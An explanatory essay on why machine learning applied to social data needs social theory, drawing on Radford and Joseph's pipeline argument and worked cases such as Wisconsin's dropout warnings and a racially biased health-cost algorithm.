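# Why machine learning on social data needs social theory at each stage, and what goes wrong without it

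## The argument and the terms needed to follow it

Machine learning is a family of methods in which a computer derives a rule from recorded examples instead of following one that a person wrote. Researchers, companies and public agencies apply it widely to social data, meaning data that people produce or that others record about them, such as surveys, government files, social media posts and search logs. They use the resulting models to measure and predict what people do, and sometimes to explain it.

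In *Theory In, Theory Out*, Radford and Joseph (2020) review machine learning on social data. They count accurate forecasts of state election polls among its successes, and contrast them with attempts to detect criminality or sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Critics have likened those attempts to physiognomy, the discredited practice of explaining behaviour by body type. Radford and Joseph argue that each step of building and using a model of people raises problems that technical solutions alone cannot solve. To address them, researchers also need social theory, roughly the scientific knowledge of things like class, race, family and partisanship.

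A technical fix here means a change to the data, the algorithm or the metric that does not settle what the quantities mean. Suppose a team wants to know how partisan people are and has both their votes and their tweets. The team can collect more tweets or train a larger model, but neither step shows whether votes or tweets measure partisanship better, because that depends on what partisanship is.

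### Supervised learning in one example

Many of these models come from supervised learning, in which the examples include the right answers. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) describes one such task. A long-running survey had followed thousands of American families with a child born around 2000. In a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers tried to predict the children's school grades at age 15 from survey data collected up to age nine.

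The features, or input variables, were 12,942 survey responses about matters such as family income, the parents' relationship and the child's behaviour in class. The outcome, or variable to predict, was the child's grade point average, on a scale from 1.00 to 4.00. Each child's recorded outcome is called a label. Researchers received the features and labels for 2,121 children as training data. They used these data to adjust their models until the predictions came close to the labels.

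A close match on the training data proves little. With six times as many features as children, some combination of features will match the grades by coincidence. The organisers therefore kept back the grades of other children and scored every entry on these held-out data. The score was R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the actual grade average of held-out child $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the mean grade in the training data. The denominator is the total squared error from ignoring the features and guessing the training mean for every child. For example, if three held-out children have averages of 2, 3 and 4 and the training mean is 3, guessing the mean gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 2. A model that predicts 2.5, 3 and 3.5 has a total squared error of 0.5, so its R² is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75.

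Perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the mean scores 0. A model that does worse than guessing the mean scores below 0, with no lower limit, according to the documentation for *r2_score*, a function in the programming library scikit-learn. The best entry for grades scored 0.19, so its squared error was only 19% smaller than that of guessing the mean, despite the thousands of features. A baseline is a simple model against which researchers compare a complex one, and the mean is the crudest. A model's improvement over a baseline is called its skill.

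R² cannot show whether the outcome was the right one to predict, because its formula contains only recorded values and predictions of them. The grades in the Challenge were the children's own reports for four subjects. How much the children had learned is a construct, a concept that nobody can observe directly. Anyone who used the reported grades to study it would be using them as a proxy, a recorded variable in place of the construct. Health need is another construct, and one American algorithm used the cost of care as a proxy for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct that its users say it captures. A model could predict reported grades perfectly and still be a poor guide to learning if those grades had low construct validity.

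Yes-or-no outcomes need other scores. The Challenge had three such outcomes, and their base rates (the share of cases recorded as "yes") varied widely in the training data, from 6% for eviction to 21% for a layoff and 23% for job training. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that these differences make R² values hard to compare across outcomes. Researchers often start instead from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts cases by predicted and recorded outcome. The one below uses invented numbers for 1,000 held-out families, 60 of them with an eviction on record.

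| | Model predicts eviction | Model predicts no eviction |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction on record | 30 true positives | 30 false negatives |
| No eviction on record | 70 false positives | 870 true negatives |

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" predictions that are correct, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. Recall is the share of actual "yes" cases that the model finds, here 30 out of 60, or 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.375. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so flagging everybody does not produce a good F1.

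Plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is misleading when the base rate is low. This model is correct for 900 families in 1,000. A model that never predicts an eviction is correct for 940 but identifies none of the evicted families. Which error matters more depends on how the model is used. A charity offering rent support can tolerate false positives that would be unjust if a landlord were screening tenants. All these scores are also calculated as if the record were true. If a family was forced out but never reported an eviction, a model's correct prediction is counted as a false positive.

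### What counts as social theory

Radford and Joseph define social theory broadly. It includes constructs that scientists have defined, such as race, class, gender, inequality and the family, as well as their causes and their effects on one another. The definition covers both grand accounts of how societies sort people into races and modest regularities such as homophily, which is that people tend to associate with others like themselves. This breadth makes the thesis easier to defend, because almost anyone who thinks hard about what a variable means and checks the relevant research is already using theory in this sense.

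Their example is racial formation theory, which the sociologists Omi and Winant set out in *Racial Formation in the United States*. According to the theory, political, economic and social forces continually make and remake racial categories. Global Social Theory, a reference site, quotes Omi and Winant's definition of racial formation as a historical process in which racial identities are "created, lived out, transformed, and destroyed".

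The racial categories in a dataset can change over time, as they did in the US census. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) traces how the census classified Black Americans. In 1870 and 1880 it had a separate category, "mulatto", for people of mixed Black and other ancestry. The 1890 census added "quadroon" for people with one quarter Black ancestry. In 1900 only "Negro" remained. "Mulatto" returned in 1910 and 1920, then disappeared for good in 1930, when the census began to classify anyone with any African ancestry as "Negro". Somebody born in 1865 to one Black and one white parent could have changed category several times even though their ancestry stayed the same.

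The racial categories used in the US census are still changing. The Census Bureau classes people who report a Lebanese, Iranian or Egyptian origin as White. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian et al., 2026), from the Pew Research Center, puts the Middle Eastern and North African population in 2024 at 3.1 million when counting by ancestry alone, and at 5.2 million when birthplace, language, family relationship and race also count. The government adopted a separate category for this group in 2024 but has twice delayed its introduction. A rule proposed by the Census Bureau, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), would restrict census questions on characteristics such as race.

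In a machine learning dataset, race is usually a single column. Benthall concludes that such a column holds no stable "ground truth", the correct answers against which researchers score a model. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Hanna, Denton and colleagues similarly object that research on fair algorithms treats race as a fixed attribute of a person and so plays down the institutions that produce racial inequality. Whoever builds a model has to decide whether the column should record what people call themselves, what an official wrote down or how strangers see them. These can differ, and a higher accuracy score does not show which one the project needs.

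Social theory does not always give a single answer. Radford and Joseph acknowledge that there are other scientific definitions of race and that scholars still argue over its causes and consequences. They recommend using several competing theories, partly because the disagreements show which technical trade-offs matter most.

### Six stages and four demands

The first half of the paper, "Theory In", covers the building of a model. Radford and Joseph treat it as a pipeline, an ordered series of stages:

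1. Problem selection and framing. Researchers decide what to study and why it matters. Often they take a problem because the data for it are at hand.
2. Outcome definition. They choose what the model will predict and argue that it captures the construct. The easy course is to use a variable that the dataset already contains.
3. Data selection. They decide whose records to include. Precedent and convenience tend to guide the choice, and every dataset leaves something out.
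4. Feature engineering. They turn raw records into input variables. Keeping whatever raises the score does not separate a genuine signal from a spurious one.
5. Annotation. Where the data lack a label, people read the material and assign one. Adding annotators is unlikely to produce agreement about hate speech if nobody has defined hate speech.
6. Model construction. They pick a type of model and decide how many assumptions about society to build into it.

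Radford and Joseph worry throughout about opportunism, which is the use of whatever data and methods are available, and about reliance on intuition. They admit that intuition is often good enough. Social scientists rely on it too, but they can check it against earlier theory.

The second half, "Theory Out", covers the use of a finished model and gives a checklist of four things people may want from one. Interpretability is about what the model has learned and how well. People often confuse this with why the model learned it, or with what the result teaches about society, and Radford and Joseph want separate answers to each. Generalizability is about performance in untested cases, such as whether a method for tracking unemployment through European mobile phone data would work in Algeria. Parsimony means using as few parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as possible without losing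 performance. Fairness is about whether the model adds to discrimination against some social groups.

Technical tools exist for all four, and the paper does not dismiss them, but it argues that they leave some questions unanswered. For example, running the unemployment method on Algerian data would show whether it works there but not why, so the result would be of limited help to someone deciding whether to try it in Mexico.

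The stages also depend on one another. A badly chosen outcome will distort which features look useful, and then how researchers explain the finished model. Good choices can also help later stages, since a parsimonious model is often easier to interpret.

Radford and Joseph present their paper as an attempt to join existing critiques into one. Hanna Wallach had argued that work in machine learning puts prediction ahead of explanation, producing models that perform well for unknown reasons. She and Abigail Jacobs had also raised the problem of measurement, which is that the number standing for a construct captures it imperfectly. Zeynep Tufekci, and Olteanu and colleagues, had criticised researchers for ignoring where their data come from, for instance by treating Twitter as a stand-in for all social media. Laura Nelson had argued that researchers need to develop new theory alongside their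 models, because they may not be able to tell from existing theory what to expect. Critics of the fairness literature had complained that it focuses on adjusting algorithms and gives too little attention to the structural causes of discrimination. Radford and Joseph add the claim that all these critics were objecting to the same mistake, made at different stages.

### A strong claim and a weak claim

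Radford and Joseph gave two different accounts, within a few months, of how serious it is to leave out theory. In a preprint of January 2020, they wrote that the field's troubles "arise primarily because of the lack of social theory". This is a strong claim about causes. In the abstract of the journal version, which appeared that May, they argue instead that "there is a limit to these technical solutions", and that researchers must turn to theory when they reach it. This weak claim is compatible with technical fixes solving most of the problems.

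The journal version also contains concessions that the preprint lacks. Social theory is of little use for purely computational problems, such as drawing samples efficiently from a complicated probability distribution. For other problems, such as locating a consenting person from WiFi signals, greater accuracy is reason enough. However, both versions still refer to problems "only social theory can solve".

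The two claims need different evidence. A model can fail because of a programming error, because it had too few training cases, or because something happened that no feature could have recorded. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed the family of a girl whose grades were far below the prediction, probably because her father had died after the survey collected its last features. If such failures are common, they count against the strong claim but not the weak one. To refute the weak claim at a given stage, someone would have to show that a technical procedure can settle every decision made there, including what the variables mean.

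Radford and Joseph base their argument on good and bad examples they picked from published research. Such examples can show that a technical fix was not enough at a particular stage, but they are poor evidence about what causes most failures. Finding that out would require collecting failures regardless of cause and tracing each one to its source. They also hold that theory can lead to better predictions. That does not follow from either the claim about technical fixes or the claim about the causes of failures, and the way to test it is to compare models built with and without theory on held-out data.

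## Choosing the problem and deciding what the model is for

A state education department with records of attendance, test scores and graduation can use them in at least four ways. It can measure how many students in each district leave without a diploma. It can predict which of this year's eighth graders, aged 13 or 14, will fail to graduate on time. It can try to explain why students drop out. Or it can decide what to do, such as which students to tutor. The department has to pick an aim before it builds anything, because a model that serves one aim may be useless for another.

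Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested which facts about individual students improved predictions of graduation once a model already had facts about their schools and districts. Attendance helped most. That is all a forecaster needs to know, but someone who wants to explain dropout also needs to know why students miss school, because they may already be failing, ill or looking after a sibling. The finding also doesn't show that fining the parents of absent students would produce more graduates. The model's accuracy score is the same whether it is used to forecast graduation, explain dropout or choose a policy.

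Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a held-out score is a fair estimate of a model's average error on new cases if the held-out cases played no part in building the model, come from the same population as the new cases, and are numerous enough. Any further conclusion needs extra assumptions, which researchers have to state and defend.

### Stating the target quantity

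"Does the early warning system work?" is too vague for any data to answer. The remedy is to state the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to learn. (Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart put the demand in the title of a 2021 article, *What Is Your Estimand?*) A full statement covers which people the question concerns, what quantity is of interest for each of them and, if the question is about causes, which two situations are under comparison. It does not mention a model or a method. The vague question about Wisconsin could mean any of these:

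- Among all eighth graders in the state's public schools, how much lower is the graduation rate of students with a high-risk label than of students with a low-risk label?
- How many more students graduated than would have done if the state had never introduced the system?
- For a student on the borderline between moderate and high risk, how much does getting the high-risk label change the chance of graduating on time?

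Anyone with the records can answer the question about graduation rates by counting. The other two are about causes. In symbols, the borderline question is

$$\tau = E[\,Y(\text{high}) - Y(\text{moderate}) \mid u = 0.785\,]$$

Here $Y(\text{high})$ is 1 if a student would graduate on time after receiving the high-risk label and 0 if not, and $Y(\text{moderate})$ is defined the same way for the moderate label. $E$ is the average over students whose adjusted score $u$ is exactly at the cut-off of 0.785. Each student gets only one label, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same student. Estimating the difference therefore requires a research design that finds comparable students with different labels. More records of the same kind would not be enough.

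### When a forecast is enough

Policy researchers usually study what effect a policy has. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue that many decisions do not need that information. They imagine two people. One faces a drought and is considering a rain dance, so it matters whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. A good forecast is enough for that decision, because an umbrella has no effect on the weather.

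They express the difference in one equation. Let $X_0$ be the action, $Y$ the outcome and $\pi$ the payoff. The gain from a little more of the action is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The term before the plus sign is the direct payoff of the action, which depends on $Y$. Umbrellas are worth carrying only if it rains, so this term requires a prediction of $Y$. The term after the plus sign is the payoff from changing $Y$, which requires an estimate of the action's effect on $Y$. This second term is zero for umbrellas, but it is the only one that matters for rain dances because they have no direct payoff.

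Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for someone who dies within the year. They trained a model on the insurance claims of 65,395 patients to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on 32,695 others. They left out the first month because the operation itself may cause those deaths, which would bring the causal term back.

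Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period, compared with 4.2% of all patients. In a simulation, giving these patients' operations to eligible patients of ordinary risk averted 10,512 futile procedures a year and redirected $158 million. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year, and no forecast can show whether that trade-off is acceptable. The argument also depends on the frailest patients not gaining more from surgery than others, which Kleinberg and colleagues could check only indirectly.

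Tutoring a student who may drop out is meant to change the outcome, as a rain dance is meant to bring rain. Kleinberg and colleagues still count finding the highest-risk young people for targeted help as a prediction problem. By their own equation, a forecast is enough for this only if we already know that the help works, and that it works about as well for people at the highest risk as for those at lower risk.

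### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction wrote in *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* that the system was meant to improve schools' chances of intervening early, in a state where about 6,000 students drop out each year. The aim was therefore to choose actions, but the model produced a forecast.

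The model predicted each student's chance of graduating on time as a score between 0 and 1, using more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, disciplinary record, race, family income and facts about the student's school. Each score had a margin of error, nearly always about 0.03. Students were labeled high risk if their score plus the margin was below 0.785, low risk if their score minus the margin was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. About 11% of students were labeled high risk and 6% moderate. The department advised schools to look at high-risk students first but did not require it.

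Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 students in four cohorts of eighth graders. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of the high-risk students. The AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of ranking, was 0.80. This means that a randomly chosen student who graduated on time has a higher score than a randomly chosen student who did not about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

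The scores underestimated nearly every student's chance of graduating. An equal error across groups would not have affected the ranking, but the error was larger for White students. Where the true graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached these White students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

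Good ranking also doesn't show that the warnings helped. If schools had helped most of the high-risk students graduate, the predictions would have looked worse. Perdomo and colleagues call a successful warning a self-negating prophecy. The reverse can happen in medicine, where doctors may withhold treatment from a patient because the forecast is poor, and the patient then does badly, which confirms the forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* recommends judging such models by how they change treatment and patients' outcomes, and giving less weight to predictive performance.

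Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the warnings changed anything. Students whose adjusted scores are just below and just above a cut-off are almost alike, but they get different labels. The researchers took students within 0.01 of the cut-off, fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. They included only districts that logged on to see the scores at least once a year.

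| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both intervals include zero. When the researchers doubled the width of the band around the cut-off, the estimate for the high-risk label fell to 2.4 points, and its interval still included zero. The data are compatible with no gain, but also with a gain of 5 points, which would be large, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The results therefore do not show that the warnings failed. The estimate also applies only to borderline students and does not show what would have happened without the system.

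According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on what schools did in response. The lack of guidance is one possible reason for a small effect. Trials elsewhere have also found modest effects. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools, about half of which were randomly assigned to adopt a warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that chronic absence fell slightly after a year, with no effect on suspensions or the share of students with low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure in the same trial. At American community colleges, predictions were used to guide a specific form of support, coaching, which helped students stay enrolled,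 according to *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025).

### Students or schools

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained two models on about 160,000 students and tested them on 40,000 others. One model used every feature, while the other used only facts about schools and districts, such as class composition, average test scores, spending per pupil and local income. Among the 11% of test students with the lowest scores from each model, the on-time graduation rate was 61% for the full model and 68% for the school and district model.

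They conclude that the simpler model would have targeted help just as well. If a programme raises everyone's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group. In a grade of about 65,000 students, 11% is about 7,150, so the programme would add about 360 graduates either way.

That conclusion depends on how the programme works. The full model's list would include about 2,790 students who would not graduate on time without help, and the simpler model's list about 2,290. If the programme enabled one in ten of those students to graduate on time, it would add about 280 on-time graduates with the full model and 230 with the simpler one. The Wisconsin estimates come from borderline students, so they cannot show which pattern holds among students at greater risk.

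Targeting by school also misses struggling students in good schools. A tenth of the test students were not high risk under the school and district model, even though a model with all the features gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. But targeting by school allows remedies that no individual score would suggest, such as smaller classes. Five of more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that warnings for whole schools or districts would be as reliable and much easier to act on. The result depends on Wisconsin's severe segregation, which makes students in the same school resemble each other, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places like New York City.

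The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, telling districts it wanted to explore tools that would meet the current needs of schools and students. As of August 2026, it had not restored them.

### The case against deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan object more broadly to predicting individuals' futures and deciding what to do with them on that basis. One of their examples is pretrial risk, the chance that somebody awaiting trial will miss court or commit another crime if released. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes their complaint that treating this as a prediction problem does nothing "to increase our understanding of the underlying phenomenon" or to help anyone find better interventions.

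Recht counters this with a century of evidence that simple formulas predict at least as well as experts. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois Parole Board by adding up 21 yes-or-no factors. The sum matched or beat two prison psychiatrists at predicting who would break parole, and Burgess hoped it would make parole more liberal. A 2000 review of 136 such comparisons found that formulas were clearly more accurate in 46% of them and experts in under 6%, while the rest were close to ties.

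Recht also explains why the result is so consistent. In these comparisons, both sides choose from a short list of possible outcomes, use the same recorded facts, and are scored on their average success. Under those rules, a formula fitted to past averages is nearly unbeatable. This is a good reason to prefer a formula to a psychiatrist's guess when a prediction is needed, but it does not answer the complaint about interventions, because the comparisons took the available decisions as given.

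Evidence about what happens when people use predictions is more relevant. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculate that four uses of algorithms would each save the government more than they cost. In a simulation with past cases from New York City, an algorithm could have cut pretrial detention by up to 40% with no increase in crime or missed court dates. In a randomised trial, colleges used an algorithm to decide which new students needed remedial classes. Placements in college-level courses rose by 13.6 percentage points in English and 2.6 in mathematics, and pass rates did not fall.

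The trial is the stronger evidence, because it measured the effect of using the predictions. The New York figure assumes that judges would follow the algorithm. In Virginia, judges often overrode a similar tool, and researchers could detect no change in crime or jailing. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and argue only for more research and testing. They take the present system of pretrial detention as fixed for the foreseeable future. Ranking defendants accurately by risk is better if a city is going to detain some of them anyway, but a city willing to consider other measures needs to know why people miss court and whether something like a reminder or a free bus ticket would prevent it. Wang and colleagues are right that a risk score does not contain that information.

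### Using theory to find a problem worth solving

Radford and Joseph argue that there is no technical way to identify a good research question about society, because that takes knowledge of what researchers have already established. In their example, a team with a large collection of political tweets might predict the winners of American elections with high accuracy. But polarisation, campaign finance laws and gerrymandering (drawing district boundaries for party advantage) make most races predictable just from who already holds the seat, so the tweets would add little.

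In competitive races, the next best predictor is polling, since politics depends on opinion. But polls are expensive, and pollsters concentrate on the most prominent contests. Radford and Joseph conclude that the problem worth solving is estimating opinion in competitive races with few polls, where the same tweets might be valuable.

Even without social theory, a programmer who compared the model with a rule that always picks the incumbent would soon notice that the tweets added little. But that comparison would not explain why some races remain open, or suggest measuring opinion in those races.

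### Questions to settle before touching the data

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose that teams discuss and document whether a predictive task is legitimate before they go ahead. For the choice of problem, the cases above suggest these questions:

1. Is the aim to measure, predict, explain or choose an action? If there are several aims, which one will decide whether the project has succeeded?
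2. What is the estimand? Which people does it cover, over what period, and what is the comparison?
3. Who will use the result, and what could they do differently because of it?
4. Is the action supposed to change the predicted outcome? If so, what evidence is there that it does, and for whom?
5. Would a prediction about schools or neighbourhoods be more useful than one about individuals?
6. How well does the current method work, whether it is an expert's judgement or a one-line rule?
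7. How will the team record what people do with the predictions, and what finding would make it abandon the project?

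## Defining the outcome and testing whether it measures the right thing

Once a team has decided what it wants to know, it has to pick a recorded variable for the model to predict. This is easy when the outcome itself is recorded. Wisconsin wanted to forecast whether students would graduate on time, and its schools record that. Constructs such as health need, political ideology and good teaching are not recorded directly, so the team has to choose a proxy and then test how well it measures the construct.

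### From construct to recorded variable

In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) describe four levels that lead from an idea to a number, using democracy as their main example.

1. The background concept is everything that people mean by democracy, from free elections to, for some, economic equality.
2. The systematized concept is the explicit definition that a researcher adopts, such as competitive elections in which every adult can vote.
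3. The indicator is the procedure for scoring cases, such as a ten-point scale of electoral rights.
4. The scores are the results, such as 5 out of 10 for Mexico before 2000.

Someone who objects to Mexico's score may think that the scale doesn't match the researcher's definition, or that the definition itself leaves out something important. Evidence can settle the first objection, but more data about Mexico won't settle the second. Adcock and Collier count only the first as a measurement problem. They cite Paxton, who noticed that several prominent scholars had defined democracy as including universal suffrage but counted only male suffrage when scoring countries. Her revised measure, which took women's votes into account, led to substantially different findings.

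A machine learning team that trains on a ready-made column starts at the third level. If it never writes down a definition of the outcome, it has nothing to check the column against.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the term measurement model for the statistical link between a construct and recorded data. Every measurement model makes assumptions, even for something as simple as height. If $h$ is a person's true height, the $n$th measurement with a ruler is

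$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error. If the errors are random and average out to zero, the mean of many measurements will approach $h$. Heights on dating websites break this assumption. Men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would not remove the error, and the difference between the sexes would look larger than it is.

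Measuring a construct requires a further assumption. Suppose a researcher uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. The simplest model assumes that status equals income and that recorded income equals actual income. The first assumption fails for an artist with a fortune but hardly any earnings. The second failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefit system, which added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a one-month window. Someone with a monthly salary of £1,000 who was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

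### Reliability and seven kinds of validity evidence

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Jacobs and Wallach consider test-retest reliability the most relevant kind. A measure has it if repeating the measurement gives about the same result when the construct has not changed. Many American school districts rate teachers with value-added models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

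A measure can be consistent and still wrong, like bathroom scales that always read five kilos too high. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence for validity. The table gives one test for each, using income as the measure of socioeconomic status. Most of the examples are theirs.

| Kind of validity | Question | A test for income as a measure of status |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Check that chief executives score higher than baristas. |
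| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | List what the definition includes, such as wealth, education and occupation, and mark what is missing. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with validated measures of the same construct? | Compare it with an index that also includes wealth and education, and look into the disagreements. |
| Discriminant | Is it picking up a different construct? | Correlate it with gender and race. A perfect correlation with gender, or none with race, would be a warning. |
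| Predictive | Does it predict related things that played no part in building it? | See whether it predicts what people buy. |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-established findings? | Check that people with lower scores have worse health. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Find out who loses support when a benefits office relies on it. |

A test of predictive validity compares the measure with something other than the recorded outcome. Accuracy on held-out data is easy to confuse with predictive validity, but a model can do well on held-out data and still fail this test.

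Convergent evidence can also mislead. Two crime-risk scores that both treat arrests as crimes will tend to agree even if the arrest records are flawed.

No single test is enough to show that a measure is valid. Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity", and they recommend treating the various validation procedures as different sources of evidence about one question. Jacobs and Wallach add that validity is always a matter of degree.

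### The health-cost algorithm

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets in. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, predictions and outcomes of one of the most widely used algorithms at a large academic hospital.

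The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit.

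Using that prediction for the programme's purpose assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most and that they will also cost the most.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the assumption about cost on insured patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. They measured need by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that, at a given risk score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

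However, the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both findings can be true because Black patients cost, on average, $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors, but they cannot tell from their data how much each contributes.

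They then estimated the effect on admissions. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To isolate the effect of the outcome, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, changing only what each one predicted. The middle three columns show what share of all held-out patients' costs or conditions belonged to the 3% with the highest predicted risk.

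| Outcome used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained on, but never by more than 4.4 percentage points. The Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled.

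Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have made that share 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have made it 26.9%.

### Why held-out accuracy could not reveal the fault

Cost depends on how much care people need and on how much of it they get. In simplified form, let $N$ be the cost of all the care a patient needs and $U$ the cost of the part that the patient does not receive. The recorded cost is then $C = N - U$. A model that minimises squared error learns the average cost of patients with features $X$:

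$$E[C \mid X] = E[N \mid X] - E[U \mid X]$$

The model therefore lowers a patient's score by the amount of care that similar patients miss. This improves its performance on held-out data, because the costs of the held-out patients come from the same health system and are low for the same reason. The cost records do not contain $N$ and $U$ separately, so no evaluation metric calculated from predicted and recorded costs can distinguish a patient who needs little care from one who needs a lot and gets little.

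For example, suppose one patient needs $10,000 of care and receives all of it, while another needs $14,000 of care and receives $10,000. A model that predicts spending perfectly would predict $10,000 for both. Training on more patients would only make estimates of spending more precise. Removing race from the features does not help either, because this algorithm never used it.

Adding features can even make a model worse at identifying the patients who most need care. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the hospital data to train two models to predict cost. One had 150 features, including past spending and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases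 the next year, even though extra features normally improve predictions of the recorded outcome. It also selected more Black patients.

They also prove when this must happen, at least for a feature that enters the model linearly. If, among people who are alike on all the other features, the new feature rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true one, or the reverse, including it makes predictions of the true outcome worse. The same holds if it is unrelated to the true outcome. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise, more features still help. Deciding which situation applies requires data on the true outcome or an assumption about how the records came about.

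Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the risk scores with diagnoses and blood tests, separately by race. Jacobs and Wallach treat the low share of Black patients among those selected as a warning about discriminant validity, one of the seven kinds of evidence, because Black Americans have worse health on average and should have been selected more often. Patients with equal predicted costs also differed in health by race, which is a failure of predictive validity.

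### Was the repair technical?

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version of the algorithm that predicted a combination of cost and health, using the same features and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that such biases can be fixed without new statistical techniques. A sceptic could reasonably call this a successful technical fix and question whether social theory contributed to it.

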